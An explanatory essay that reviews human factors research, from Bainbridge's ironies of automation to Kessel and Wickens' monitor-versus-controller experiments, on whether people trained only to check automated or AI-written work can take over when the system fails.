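# Does checking automated work prepare people to step in when the system fails?

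## What is the difference between checking a machine's work and stepping in when it fails?

Automation more often changes people's jobs than eliminates them. A machine flies the aircraft, runs the refinery or writes the software, and a person checks whether it is working correctly. Employers usually expect the same person to take over when the machine fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have examined this arrangement since the 1960s, mainly in aviation and in process control (the running of plants such as refineries and power stations). Most of the people they studied had first learned the job by doing it. Workers who have only ever done the checking are more recent, and it is an open question whether skill at checking carries over to stepping in.

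A junior engineer at a company that runs an online service might review several thousand code changes over two years, all written by an AI system, and become good at spotting the bad ones. If the service then goes down one night while she is on call, and the outage also disables the AI system, she has no proposed change to approve or reject. She has to work out which part has failed, choose a remedy, apply it to a live system, and judge from the result whether it helped or made things worse. In *Never-Skilling*, Oakley (2026) imagines a similar case in medicine, in which a young physician at the bedside must reach a diagnosis alone while the AI system is down or confidently wrong.

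*Production work* means doing the task oneself, such as flying the aircraft, controlling the plant or writing the code. *Verification* means judging whether a machine's output or behaviour is correct, without producing it. *Intervention* means taking over when the system fails. The engineer has done a great deal of verification but no production work, which makes her a verification-only trainee. Now she has to intervene. *Transfer* is psychologists' term for the effect of practising one task on performance of another. It can be positive, zero or negative, so her two years of reviewing might help her tonight, make no difference, or leave her with habits that get in the way.

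### Detection, diagnosis and correction

Intervention is a sequence of tasks. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on how people detect failures, uses the standard division from a 1976 paper by Curry and Gai. The operator has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out what it is (diagnosis, which Curry and Gai called identification) and do something about it (correction). People can fail at any of these tasks, often because they misunderstand how the system responds to actions and disturbances (a faulty internal model) or because their information is incomplete or wrong.

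Checking gives people practice at detecting failures, some practice at diagnosing them and very little at correcting them. In a 1968 study described by Gawron, Vreuls and three colleagues had pilots monitor an autopilot during final approaches in a simulator, then made the autopilot fail. The pilots missed only 5 of 216 failures in which it drifted slowly off course, but 39 of 216 in which it simply stopped working and there was no drift to notice. Without a caution light, they took about 16 seconds on average to notice a dead autopilot and 7 to notice a drifting one. Hours of watching an autopilot plausibly improve this kind of detection. But some pilots who noticed the failure misdiagnosed it, for example by blaming pitch instead of roll. Others made mistakes in correcting it, disconnecting the wrong axis or switching off the whole autopilot when only part of it had failed. Even after the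 right disconnection, somebody still has to fly the approach, and watching a working autopilot gives no practice at that.

In a process plant, diagnosing a fault can be harder than detecting it. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. During a plant upset an outlet valve had stuck closed, but the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator, HSE. The operators could tell that something was wrong because the upset set off more alarms than they could handle, but they struggled to find the cause. The layout of the display screens made this harder, according to the accident record of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A checker who compared each reading with its expected value would have passed the valve. To find the fault,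 an operator had to disbelieve the display and reason from the rest of the plant, where liquid was going in but not coming out. Correction also went wrong, and HSE lists among the causes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The junior engineer's own trade has a well-documented case. On the night of 19 October 2025, a large part of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Other machines find the database through DNS, the internet's address book, and several copies of an automated program keep its entry there up to date. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which removed every address for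 the database in the affected region. The program had checked that its addresses were newer than the existing ones, but only once, before starting, and the result was no longer valid by the time it wrote them.

A careful reviewer might have caught that flaw by reading, and verification is most useful in cases like this. After the addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m., the engineers had a different job. Noticing the failure took no skill, because everything that tried to connect to the database failed at once. The engineers took fifty minutes to diagnose the problem and until 2:25 a.m. to restore the addresses, which the automation could not do. The recovery then set off a second failure. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to re-register a huge number of them, but the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries piled up. AWS had no established procedure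 for this, and the engineers spent nearly two hours on work that was nothing like approving or rejecting code changes. They tried several remedies, taking some care not to make matters worse, before they cut back the incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14 a.m.

Some kinds of checking give more practice at diagnosis than others. A reviewer who must explain why an output is wrong does more diagnosis than one who only rejects it, and a reviewer who rewrites the faulty part is doing production work. But reviewers who only explain or reject outputs don't get to act on a malfunctioning system and see how it responds.

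### Deskilling and never-skilling

These cases show what intervention demands, but not how someone trained only to check the machine's work would cope. The pilots in the 1968 study already knew how to fly, and most of the literature has the same limitation. When a machine takes over the work, people can lose a skill through disuse (*deskilling*) or never acquire it because the machine did the work during their training (*never-skilling*).

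*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the feel for a strategic omission. If the lawyer had already drafted hundreds of contracts, the worry is deskilling, and a refresher is an option. A lawyer who started out reviewing AI drafts would never have developed that feel and would need the original training.

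Most of the terms for the second problem come from medicine. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, calls it "upskilling inhibition", meaning that trainees miss the hard cases that would have built their diagnostic judgement and their confidence in it. A 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* has spread the term "never-skilling". Oakley notes that the condition is hard to spot because trainees with AI help can look competent until the help is missing. Cottingham (2026) reports three processes that Liu and his team propose as likely causes. The student never develops clinical reasoning because the AI supplies the answers; the student does not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it; and the student stops noticing his or her own uncertainty. The second process would impair checking as well as intervention, so a person who has never done the work may also be poor at checking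 it.

This is still largely a hypothesis. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, notes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is lacking. The evidence on deskilling is older and much larger, but it may not apply to people who never had the skill. Veterans who still take over well after years of monitoring a machine may be drawing on what they learned by hand, so their success is weak evidence about newcomers. If veterans take over badly, newcomers will probably do no better, though somebody trained from the start as a monitor might have learned to monitor in a way that a former pilot or plant operator never did.

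### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the generational problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about process plants. It starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to design the operator out of the system. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the automated system and taking over when it goes wrong.

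She argues that an operator who takes over needs two sorts of skill: stabilising the process by hand, and diagnosing the fault in order to shut the plant down or recover it. She cites studies of manual control in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly from one level to another in a few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot and corrected. Knowing how much to adjust and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy adjustment. The plant is also already malfunctioning when the operator takes over, which calls for more skill than usual.

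The argument about knowledge is more fundamental and does not depend on skills fading. An operator facing an unusual fault needs a new strategy, and can devise one only with an adequate understanding of the process. Bainbridge holds that this understanding "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The operator predicts how the plant will behave, acts on that prediction, and revises it after seeing the result. Bainbridge considers classroom teaching without practical exercises a poor substitute, because students have no framework in which the facts make sense, and because recall depends on frequent use and they have no habit of recalling the facts during the task.

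She also points out that an operator in control keeps in mind a running set of predictions and decisions about what the process is doing. This takes time to build, so manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Anyone who has to take over at once, whether experienced or new, must act on very little information about the plant's current state. Telling the person monitoring to call a supervisor doesn't help much, because the supervisor may be out of practice too.

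Her most important point for people trained only to check a machine's work follows from these premises. She wrote that there was "some concern" that the automated systems of the day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. An automated plant can look safe for twenty years because its operators learned their skills through manual work that the plant no longer offers. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also warned that training people only to recognise faults would not equip them to choose a corrective action or deal with a fault nobody had foreseen. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because people so rarely have to step in.

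In 2017 Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that cited Bainbridge's paper and judged that the problems it raised remained unsolved. The paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument depends on the claim that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Checking also uses knowledge, and it sometimes brings feedback, as when a fault that a reviewer let through turns up later in service. If that is enough, someone trained only in checking could build a sound internal model without ever touching the controls, but not if feedback has to come from their own actions. Bainbridge held that it does but didn't test this. When she wrote, researchers were already examining the question in experiments that put trained monitors at the controls.

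### Why the question presses in 2026

In Bainbridge's day, the people who monitored automation worked in control rooms and cockpits. Software engineers have since moved quickly toward the same role. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, filed a prospectus to go public. Citing the prospectus, Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, while engineers increasingly direct and review that work instead of writing code line by line. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which might be one line or a whole set of changes, so the exact share is less informative than the clear upward trend. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic puts Claude's share in the low single digits before February 2025. It expects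 that people will stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as the engineers' own.

Engineers who joined before 2025 therefore learned to program largely by hand, and they are now in the position of Bainbridge's former manual operators. Some already feel out of touch with their work. One employee Anthropic quotes describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A recruit who starts today may have no experience of programming by hand to fall back on.

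Machines may be able to do some of the repairs as well. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade after which tens of thousands of training jobs crashed. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. But this depended on the AI system running and being right. In the Amazon outage, the failure also disabled some of the engineers' internal tools, which they had to repair before the rest of the recovery could go ahead.

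## Why might checking fail to teach intervention, and when could it succeed?

Bainbridge's claim about use and feedback is one of several reasons to doubt that checking prepares people to step in. Some accounts predict that a checker who takes over will be slow but capable, while another predicts that the checker could badly misunderstand the system and not find out until the machine stopped.

### What the two tasks have in common

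Two years of careful reviewing may not make a person careful in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others, using work that resembled proofreading. Volunteers practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster, and took tests before and after on marking other kinds of words. In a companion experiment, people who had learned to judge the areas of rectangles mostly improved less on other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements, and that "attention" and "accuracy" are not general abilities that exercise can strengthen.

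They were rather vague about what an element was. Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, proposed a definite unit, the production rule, which pairs a condition with an action. One rule for editing text might be "if the goal is to reach a certain line and this is not that line, move down one." Skill at one task helps with another to the extent that both use the same rules, and a researcher can count the shared rules before running the experiment.

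Anderson and Singley used this idea to predict how well people would move between text editors. Two editors, ED and EDT, worked line by line and required nearly the same steps, though their command names differed. A third, EMACS, worked on the whole screen and required quite different steps. People who spent two days on one line editor and then switched to the other were almost as fast on the third day as people who had used it from the start. They were slower only at finding the right line, which the two editors handled differently. People who switched from the line editors to EMACS did much worse. On the fifth day, they were considerably slower than people who had used EMACS from the start, though faster than those people had been on their first day.

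Another group spent four days retyping an edited text before moving to EMACS, and gained nearly as much as the people who had used the line editors. Anderson suggests that they had learned to read the correction marks on the page. They are roughly comparable to verification-only trainees, because they knew what needed to be done but hadn't practiced doing it.

Checking and intervening both require a person to read the displays, know the normal values and recognise a reading that doesn't fit. If transfer between tasks depends on the skills they share, a practised checker should be good at detecting failures but little better than a beginner at correcting them, unless the checking included writing repairs.

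Anderson's theory leaves little room for checking to harm people's ability to intervene. He and Singley built a version of the text editor EMACS with the keys shuffled, so that the command for erasing a letter instead moved the cursor down a line. People who switched to it were slower for a day but had largely caught up by the next, and when they returned to ordinary EMACS they picked up where they had left off. The exception is a habit that carries over intact but is wrong for the new situation. For example, reviewers are used to rejecting bad output and waiting for a better version, which may never come during an outage.

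### Rules that work in one direction

Two tasks can involve the same subject but use different rules. In Anderson's account, a learner starts with facts, which can be used for any purpose, and solves early problems slowly by imitating examples. Practice condenses these steps into a few rules, a process he calls knowledge compilation. The new rules are fast and use little working memory, but each applies only under its own condition.

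*The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) gives an example from LISP, a programming language in which the function `car` returns the first item in a list. Someone reading a program needs the rule that when the goal is to work out what `car` returns for a list, the answer is the first item. Someone writing a program needs a different rule, which is to use `car` when the goal is to get the first item of a list. Both rules rest on the same fact, but according to this theory, practising one does not improve the other. A checker's rules start from an output on the screen and end in a verdict, so they don't apply when the machine has stopped and there is no output.

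An experiment by Anderson and Neves came close to comparing checking work with producing it. People spent ten days giving the reason for each step in finished proofs, in a system resembling formal logic, but became little better at constructing proofs. Both tasks use the same postulates, but justifying a step means finding a rule that fits what is already on the page, while constructing a proof means finding a path from the premises to a conclusion that may be many steps away. Anderson concedes that the sample was very small and the scoring informal, so the result is suggestive at best.

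Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of direction more carefully. Their students memorised the times of sporting events, which followed a hidden pattern for each sport. For example, the second skydiving session was always two days later and one hour earlier than the first. The students then had to work out one time from the other, and they practised each sport in only one direction until the experimenters introduced the reverse. In the first experiment, with 28 students over four days, students took 0.39 seconds longer in the reverse direction on the last day for patterns they had practised both ways for only a day or two. There was no difference for patterns they had practised both ways for longer. When a second experiment doubled the daily practice and added a day, the extra time rose to 0.60 seconds.

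The penalty for working in the unpractised direction grew with one-way practice, as the theory requires, but it was small compared with the average answer time, which was about eight seconds in the second experiment. Students could still use the fact itself, "two days later and one hour earlier", which applies equally well in either direction. Pennington et al. (1995), in *Transfer of Training between Cognitive Subskills*, raise the same difficulty for the theory. They found substantially more transfer between reading and writing LISP than it predicted, and attributed the extra transfer to what learners had worked out about the facts of the language.

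So practice at judging probably contributes something to producing, but without compiled rules, a checker who takes over must reason from facts, one step at a time, while keeping the goal and the state of the system in mind. Anderson traces many errors by programming students to this kind of overload. They lose track of a goal they mentioned minutes earlier, or forget the detail that separates two similar rules and apply the wrong one. A trainee who has only checked work might therefore handle a fault quite well in a quiet room with unlimited time, but handle the same fault badly with alarms sounding. Trainees who have had to explain their verdicts should also do better than those who only gave them, since explaining adds to the facts they can use.

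The conditions of practice can also favour one skill over the other. In an experiment with a dungeon game, Lewis and Anderson told some players immediately when they had entered a room that led nowhere, and left others to discover it. The players who were told immediately chose more correct moves, but the others were better at recognising that they had gone wrong.

### Controlling a system and answering questions about it

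If a checker has to fall back on facts, it matters whether the facts people can state are any use for control. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found signs that they may not be. In one of their tasks people ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce on each turn, with the aim of holding output at 9,000 tons. Nobody told them how the factory worked. Its output followed the equation

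P(t) = 2·W(t) − P(t−1)

where W is the workforce in hundreds, P is the output in thousands of tons, and the program kept both between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of turns it also moved the output one step up or down at random. Leaving the random part aside, 800 workers turn an output of 5,000 tons into 11,000. Keep the same 800 workers, and the next output is back at 5,000. A person who expects more workers to mean more sugar will find this maddening.

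Afterwards people answered written questions, such as what output would follow from a given workforce and previous output. Practice improved their control of the factory but not their answers, while verbal instruction alone improved their answers but not their control. Across ten experimental conditions, nine of the correlations between control and answers were negative. The average was −0.31, on a scale where −1 would mean that the best controllers always gave the worst answers. Broadbent and his colleagues came to argue that there are two modes of learning, one deliberate and easy to report, the other passive and hard to put into words. If they are right, a trainee who can answer every question about a plant might still run it no better than a novice, and a written exam would be poor evidence of readiness.

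Berry later helped to test a simpler explanation. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) argues that good controllers stay near the target and so see fewer of the factory's possible states. The questions sample all 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, but the 38 students, who ran the factory for two blocks of thirty turns, each met only about 20 different combinations per block. In the second block, students who were on target more often had met fewer combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The direct correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. In the original study, too, only one of the ten correlations was significant by itself, although their average was significant.

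Success on the control task is also weak evidence that anybody has learned how the system works, consciously or not. The students hit the target range on about eight turns in thirty in the first block and nine in the second. Buchner and colleagues simulated a person who ignores the factory and hires 900 workers on every turn, and this strategy scored just over ten.

Taatgen and Wallach (2002), in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, also assume no hidden mode of learning. Their computer model of a player stores each turn as a separate memory, for example that 800 workers and a previous output of 3,000 tons led to an output of 12,000 tons. On later turns it retrieves the memory that best matches the current situation and the target. They argue that this is enough to explain how people can run the factory yet do poorly on the questions.

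These explanations make the finding much less puzzling, but they are not reassuring about checkers. If people know a system largely by remembering situations, their knowledge extends about as far as the situations they have met. Competent automation keeps a plant near its target, so someone who watches it for years sees the same narrow range of situations as a good player of the sugar factory. A failure pushes the plant out of that range, so the trainee would probably cope with small upsets but not large ones. It is harder to say how far the experiment applies to checkers, because Berry and Broadbent gave people instruction or practice at controlling, but no practice at checking a machine's control.

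### Learning from one's own actions

Bainbridge's own objection concerns where knowledge of a process comes from, and a little algebra shows how watching can fail to supply it, however attentive the watcher. Take an imaginary plant, far simpler than a real one, purely as an illustration. Let x be the gap between a tank's temperature and its target, and u the correction applied by an automatic controller. From one step to the next,

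x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

The number a describes what the plant does if left alone. Below 1, a deviation dies away; above 1, it grows. The number b is the strength of the plant's response to a correction. The controller sets u(t) = −k·x(t) with k = 0.8, so it pushes back by 0.8 units for every degree of deviation. Putting the two equations together gives

x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t)

Plant A has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, so a − 0.8b = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Plant B has a = 1.3 and b = 1.0, so a − 0.8b = 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. In both plants, a deviation of 8 degrees falls to 4, then 2, then 1. The corrections are also the same (−6.4, −3.2, −1.6), so watching them as well as the temperature doesn't help distinguish the plants. Any other plant with a − 0.8b = 0.5 would look the same.

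When the controller fails, u becomes zero. In plant A, a deviation of 10 degrees shrinks by 10% a step, to about 6 degrees after five steps. In plant B, the same deviation grows by 30% a step and exceeds 37 degrees after five steps. Plant A's operator can leave the temperature alone and look for the fault, but plant B's operator has to act at once. Neither can tell from years of watching which plant they have.

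| Situation | Deviation at each step, plant A | Deviation at each step, plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller working normally (k = 0.8) | shrinks by 50% | shrinks by 50% |
| Controller off | shrinks by 10% | grows by 30% |
| Only a quarter of each correction gets through | shrinks by 20% | grows by 10% |
| Controller at half its usual setting (k = 0.4) | shrinks by 30% | shrinks by 10% |

A watcher can learn the controller's rule. Applying it by hand, pushing back 0.8 units per degree, would steady either plant if only the controller had failed. If a valve sticks and lets through only a quarter of each correction, the same rule still settles plant A, but plant B slowly drifts out of control. Plant B's operator must then push back more per degree than the controller ever did, and normal operation doesn't show how much more.

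Control engineers face this problem, which they call closed-loop identification, when they fit a mathematical model to data from a working plant. If a simple controller with fixed settings bases every correction on the plant's output, records of any length may fit many different plants. The usual remedies are to add a test signal to the controls or to switch the controller between settings. Kessel and Wickens write in *The Internal Model* that one advantage a person at the controls has over someone who only monitors the system is the freedom to test a hunch by feeding a signal into it.

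Moray (1980) similarly argues in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that instability makes real plants hard to control by hand. It does not affect a supervisor's work while the automation runs normally, but it may matter again during a failure. Bainbridge adds that a controller can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. For example, if plant A deteriorated until a reached 1.1, it would be unstable on its own, but the controller would still reduce its deviations by 30% each step.

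Only this mechanism implies that more of the same watching is useless. A trainee with ten years at the screen should be no better at taking over than one with ten weeks. Tests of ordinary checking would miss the problem, because a person who mistakes plant B for plant A will still predict plant B's normal behaviour perfectly.

### When watching could be enough

The same algebra shows that a watcher could learn the plant if the controller's setting varied. At half its usual setting, deviations shrink by 30% a step in plant A but only 10% in plant B, so the watcher can tell them apart. Somebody who knew both settings could calculate a and b: in plant A, a − 0.8b = 0.5 and a − 0.4b = 0.7, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Real automation often has several modes, and a trainee who sees it change modes, and knows when it does, can learn more than one who sees only a single mode.

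Visible disturbances can also help, but only if they enter by the same route as the corrections. If a batch of cold liquid lowers the temperature by one degree, both plants start one degree down and halve the gap at every step, so the watcher can't tell them apart. But if the heater briefly delivers one unit more than the controller set, the temperature moves by half a degree in plant A and a whole degree in plant B. This reveals b, and a follows from it. To learn this, the watcher must see the size of the extra heat as well as its effect.

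Checking might also teach intervention if the checker predicts the effect of an action and then finds out whether the prediction was right. The action must depart from the machine's routine, because a person with the wrong model of the plant can still correctly predict what it will do when left alone. If an instructor raises the heat slightly after the trainee has committed to a figure for the effect, the trainee gets much the same information as from turning the knob. On this reasoning, operating the controls helps because it provides variation and feedback, which a trainee can also get when someone else operates them. Bainbridge would presumably object that manual skill still requires hands-on practice.

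People may not use such information. Buchner and colleagues expected more varied experience of the sugar factory to teach students more about it, so in a second experiment they gave one group a new output target in every block. These students met more combinations of output and workforce than a group with a constant target (about 40 versus 31), but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 versus 9.7 out of 24), probably because there were too many separate cases to memorise. They did learn the simple pattern that the largest or smallest possible workforce produces the largest or smallest possible output. Variety seems to help when it exposes a pattern people can grasp, but otherwise it may just confuse them.

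It probably also matters whether checkers try to find an answer before they see the machine's. Anderson cites evidence that feedback builds a skill only if it signals an error without giving away the answer. Learners who can copy the answer get better at copying. Most checkers see the machine's answer first, which on this view would hinder learning. A trainee who commits to a diagnosis or a remedy before looking at the machine's is doing part of the production work.

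Code review could meet these conditions more easily than watching a control panel, because every change is an action on the service. Before a change is released, the junior engineer could write down how she expects it to affect response times, then check the measurements afterwards. She would be predicting the effects of actions and getting feedback, which she doesn't get if she only approves the change and opens the next one. But nearly all of those changes are released while the service is healthy, so even after many correct predictions she would know little about how it responds when half of it is down.

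## What happened when people trained only as monitors took over the controls?

In 1978 Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens, of the University of Illinois, trained students to monitor an autopilot and then gave them its controls. Three days of monitoring gave the students no lasting advantage over beginners, whereas students who started at the controls later became better monitors. Kessel and Wickens reported the experiment at a conference and then in a journal article, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982). The students who began as monitors resembled people trained only to check automated work, but the experiment tested only whether they noticed failures.

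### Eighteen students and a joystick

The task was to keep a cursor on a target that moved around a small screen along a smooth, fairly predictable path. Some students steered the cursor with a joystick while a random disturbance pushed it about. Others watched an autopilot steer, with a built-in delay and a little unsteadiness to imitate a human controller.

The cursor's response to the joystick changed at unpredictable moments. Normally the joystick mainly controlled the cursor's speed and, to a lesser extent, its acceleration. In a failure, the constant governing acceleration jumped from 0.3 to 0.9. The same push then left the cursor drifting three times as fast after the stick returned to the centre, so anyone steering had to start slowing it well before it reached the target. The computer introduced failures only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise a visible jump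 could have revealed the change.

Students pressed a trigger on the joystick as soon as they noticed a change. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained about five failures, and there were fifteen trials on each day of testing. In ten of them the students also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with their left hand. Kessel and Wickens rated accuracy from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, taking false alarms into account, and combined it with speed:

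score = 10 × accuracy − delay in seconds

A student with an accuracy of 0.9 who took three seconds to respond would score 6.

Eighteen male students took part on six consecutive days. Six of them controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. Another six did the reverse, and the last six monitored throughout. Each three-day session had one day of training, then two days of testing.

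| Students tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-time controllers | First-time monitors | Controllers better, F(1,10) = 18.4 |
| Monitors who had controlled first | First-time monitors | Former controllers better, F(1,10) = 5.19 |
| Monitors who had already monitored for three days | First-time monitors | No reliable difference |
| Controllers who had monitored first | First-time controllers | Former monitors better on the first day of testing, level on the second; no reliable difference overall |

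F compares the difference between groups with the spread within them. With twelve people in a comparison, chance alone would produce an F above 4.96 about one time in twenty.

The former controllers were better monitors, apparently because working the controls had taught them what to look for. They relied on different perceptual cues from monitors without manual experience, according to the 1982 article. Familiarity with the laboratory does not fully explain their advantage, because the students who monitored throughout had spent as much time there and gained nothing measurable from their first three days. The advantage also could not have come from the feel of the stick, because everyone who monitored had only the screen to go on. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators. On this evidence, those skills help with monitoring as well as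 with taking over.

Monitoring was much less help to the students who later took the controls. They did better than beginners on the first day of testing, but the difference was gone by the second.

With only six people per group, the averages of two groups must differ by about 1.3 standard deviations to be statistically distinguishable, and the experiment would miss a true difference of one standard deviation about two times in three. The abstracts of both papers report no transfer from monitoring to controlling, but the data cannot establish that there was none. The benefit of controlling for later monitoring barely reached statistical significance (F = 5.19 against a threshold of 4.96), and the conference paper does not test whether one effect was larger than the other.

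Kessel and Wickens also thought that monitoring might interfere with learning to control. In an earlier study, reported in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), five people performed both roles, and the controllers' advantage was only about a fifth as large as in their later study. Monitors scored the same in both studies, but controllers did better in the later one, where they had never monitored. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the people who did both jobs came to depend on what they saw and neglected what they felt through the stick. If so, the former monitors in the later experiment should have done worse at the controls than beginners, but they didn't.

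### Noticing without recovering

In both roles, the students' job ended when they noticed the failure. Pressing the trigger restored the cursor's normal behaviour, and if a student missed the change, the computer gradually restored it after six seconds, so nobody had to control a malfunctioning system for long. The students also had nothing to diagnose, because only one kind of failure occurred and they had practised with it on the training day. Gawron writes that this research found monitors slower to detect failures and to recover from them, but the experiment included no recovery task that could be timed. In the Amazon outage, by comparison, every step except noticing the failure took skill.

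The computer measured control by recording how closely the students kept the cursor on the target. Kessel and Wickens used these scores to show that the second task interfered with steering. A comparison between former monitors and beginners would have been more informative about taking over, but the conference paper doesn't include one.

Kessel and Wickens gave the former monitors a full day of joystick practice before the first day of testing, so the results don't show how the monitors performed in their first few minutes at the controls. An operator who has to step in when a system fails doesn't get a day to practice first. If the former monitors had been tested immediately, their early advantage over beginners might have been larger, or they might have struggled.

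It is hard to say how far results from joystick experiments apply to other work. Wickens and Kessel argued in 1977 that a person who adapts to a change in the controls can keep the error on the screen small while having to move the stick differently. The person holding the stick can then feel signs of a failure that a monitor cannot see on the screen. If that explains most of the controllers' advantage, the advantage has little relevance to a plant operator who types in settings, and none to the junior engineer repairing an online service.

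But a later test did not support the explanation. Kessel and Wickens gave people a joystick with either no resistance or 520 grams of resistance, expecting failures to be harder to detect with the loose stick. Gawron reports that they were not. The test did not remove feel entirely, because people could still sense the position of their hand. They also knew how they had just tried to move the cursor and could compare that with how it moved. Anyone who acts on a system can make that comparison, with or without a stick.

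### Learning from a good controller

Brigham and Laios (*Ergonomics*, 1975) measured how well people controlled a laboratory process plant, known as "leaky cans", after watching a machine control it. They varied what people could learn about the plant. *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems* (Umbers, 1976) reports that people did best when they had instructions about the plant and could also see what was happening between its input and its output. They even outperformed the automatic controller, which had only the input and output to work with. A chart of past readings made practically no difference.

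People who had observed the automatic controller did almost as well as the best group, as long as the plant stayed on the course the controller would have followed. When it left that course, their performance got worse. They did not seem to have formed a satisfactory internal model of the plant, and could control it only within a limited range of conditions.

Watching had apparently taught them the controller's routine but not how the plant responds to other actions. It made them nearly competent at controlling the plant in normal conditions. Umbers gives no figures or group sizes, so it isn't clear how far people could depart from the usual course before they got into trouble.

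Teaching theory does not reliably make up for a lack of practice at the controls. Umbers describes two experiments, one with a water bath and one with an air mixer, in which people given a scientific account of the apparatus controlled it no better than people given none. In the water-bath experiment they did markedly worse. In a separate study by Brigham and Laios, instructions about the plant helped slightly, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Brigham and Laios suggested that the water bath and the air mixer were too simple for detailed information to be useful. Umbers thought the content mattered too, since both devices were hard to control mainly because of how they responded over time. In Attwood's study of paper-machine operators, people improved after learning about the system and seeing what its responses looked like. A trainee who cannot touch the controls might therefore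 gain more from seeing how the plant reacts to unusual settings than from a lecture on how it works.

An employer might not notice during normal operation that a trainee's knowledge is limited in this way. Umbers mentions a 1962 study of a liquid-washing plant in which Spencer tried to find out how good operators differed from poor ones. The differences appeared only under abnormal conditions, so Spencer could not investigate them properly.

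### Who notices a failure sooner?

Kessel and Wickens's clearest result, that people at the controls notice failures sooner than monitors do, is also the most disputed. Young had found the same thing in 1969 with a simple tracking task, in which monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to notice a failure. But Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the reverse with fifteen professional pilots. The pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, flying it by hand, leaving it to the autopilot, or controlling one axis while the autopilot handled the other. They took longer to notice a failure on an axis they were flying themselves, and according to Gawron these were the only failures they missed. Flying by hand was also the most work, according to the paper's abstract, though Gawron's review mistakenly reports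 the opposite.

*Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) reported that people at the controls detected failures faster than monitors in a simple tracking task, but more slowly in a simulated large jet. This account of the results comes from *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025).

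Rouse proposed in 1981 that both results could be right, which Gawron finds plausible. In his account, controlling a system helps people notice a failure if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough spare attention to use them, but otherwise only keeps them busy. A student moving a cursor has attention to spare, but a pilot landing by hand in gusty wind may not. Curry and Ephrath had already set out more detailed conditions, which Micalizzi (1981) quotes in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*. They predicted that monitors would notice failures faster than controllers if steering took a lot of attention, if controllers were slow to adapt to the failure, or if the signs of the failure were faint relative to background noise.

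Wickens and Kessel designed their 1977 study to find out whether workload explained the conflict. A second task made both controllers and monitors worse at detecting failures, but making that task harder had little further effect, and controllers remained faster. In their conference paper of the same title (1977), which covers only three people, the controllers' advantage grew as the load increased. In the 1978 experiment, the second task hurt controllers more than monitors, but controllers still did better. So workload did not reverse the result in the laboratory, although balancing a second cursor is presumably much less demanding than landing an aircraft by hand.

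Gawron describes a 1980 study in which Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, while a second steering task made controllers worse. So an operator who answers messages while watching a screen is probably using capacity that monitoring needs.

Monitors also differed in what they could see. Young's monitors watched a display controlled by another person, who could adapt to the change and partly conceal it. Ephrath's pilots watched an autopilot that did not adapt, so the aircraft's deviation stayed visible. This difference, rather than workload, could explain some of the conflict between the results.

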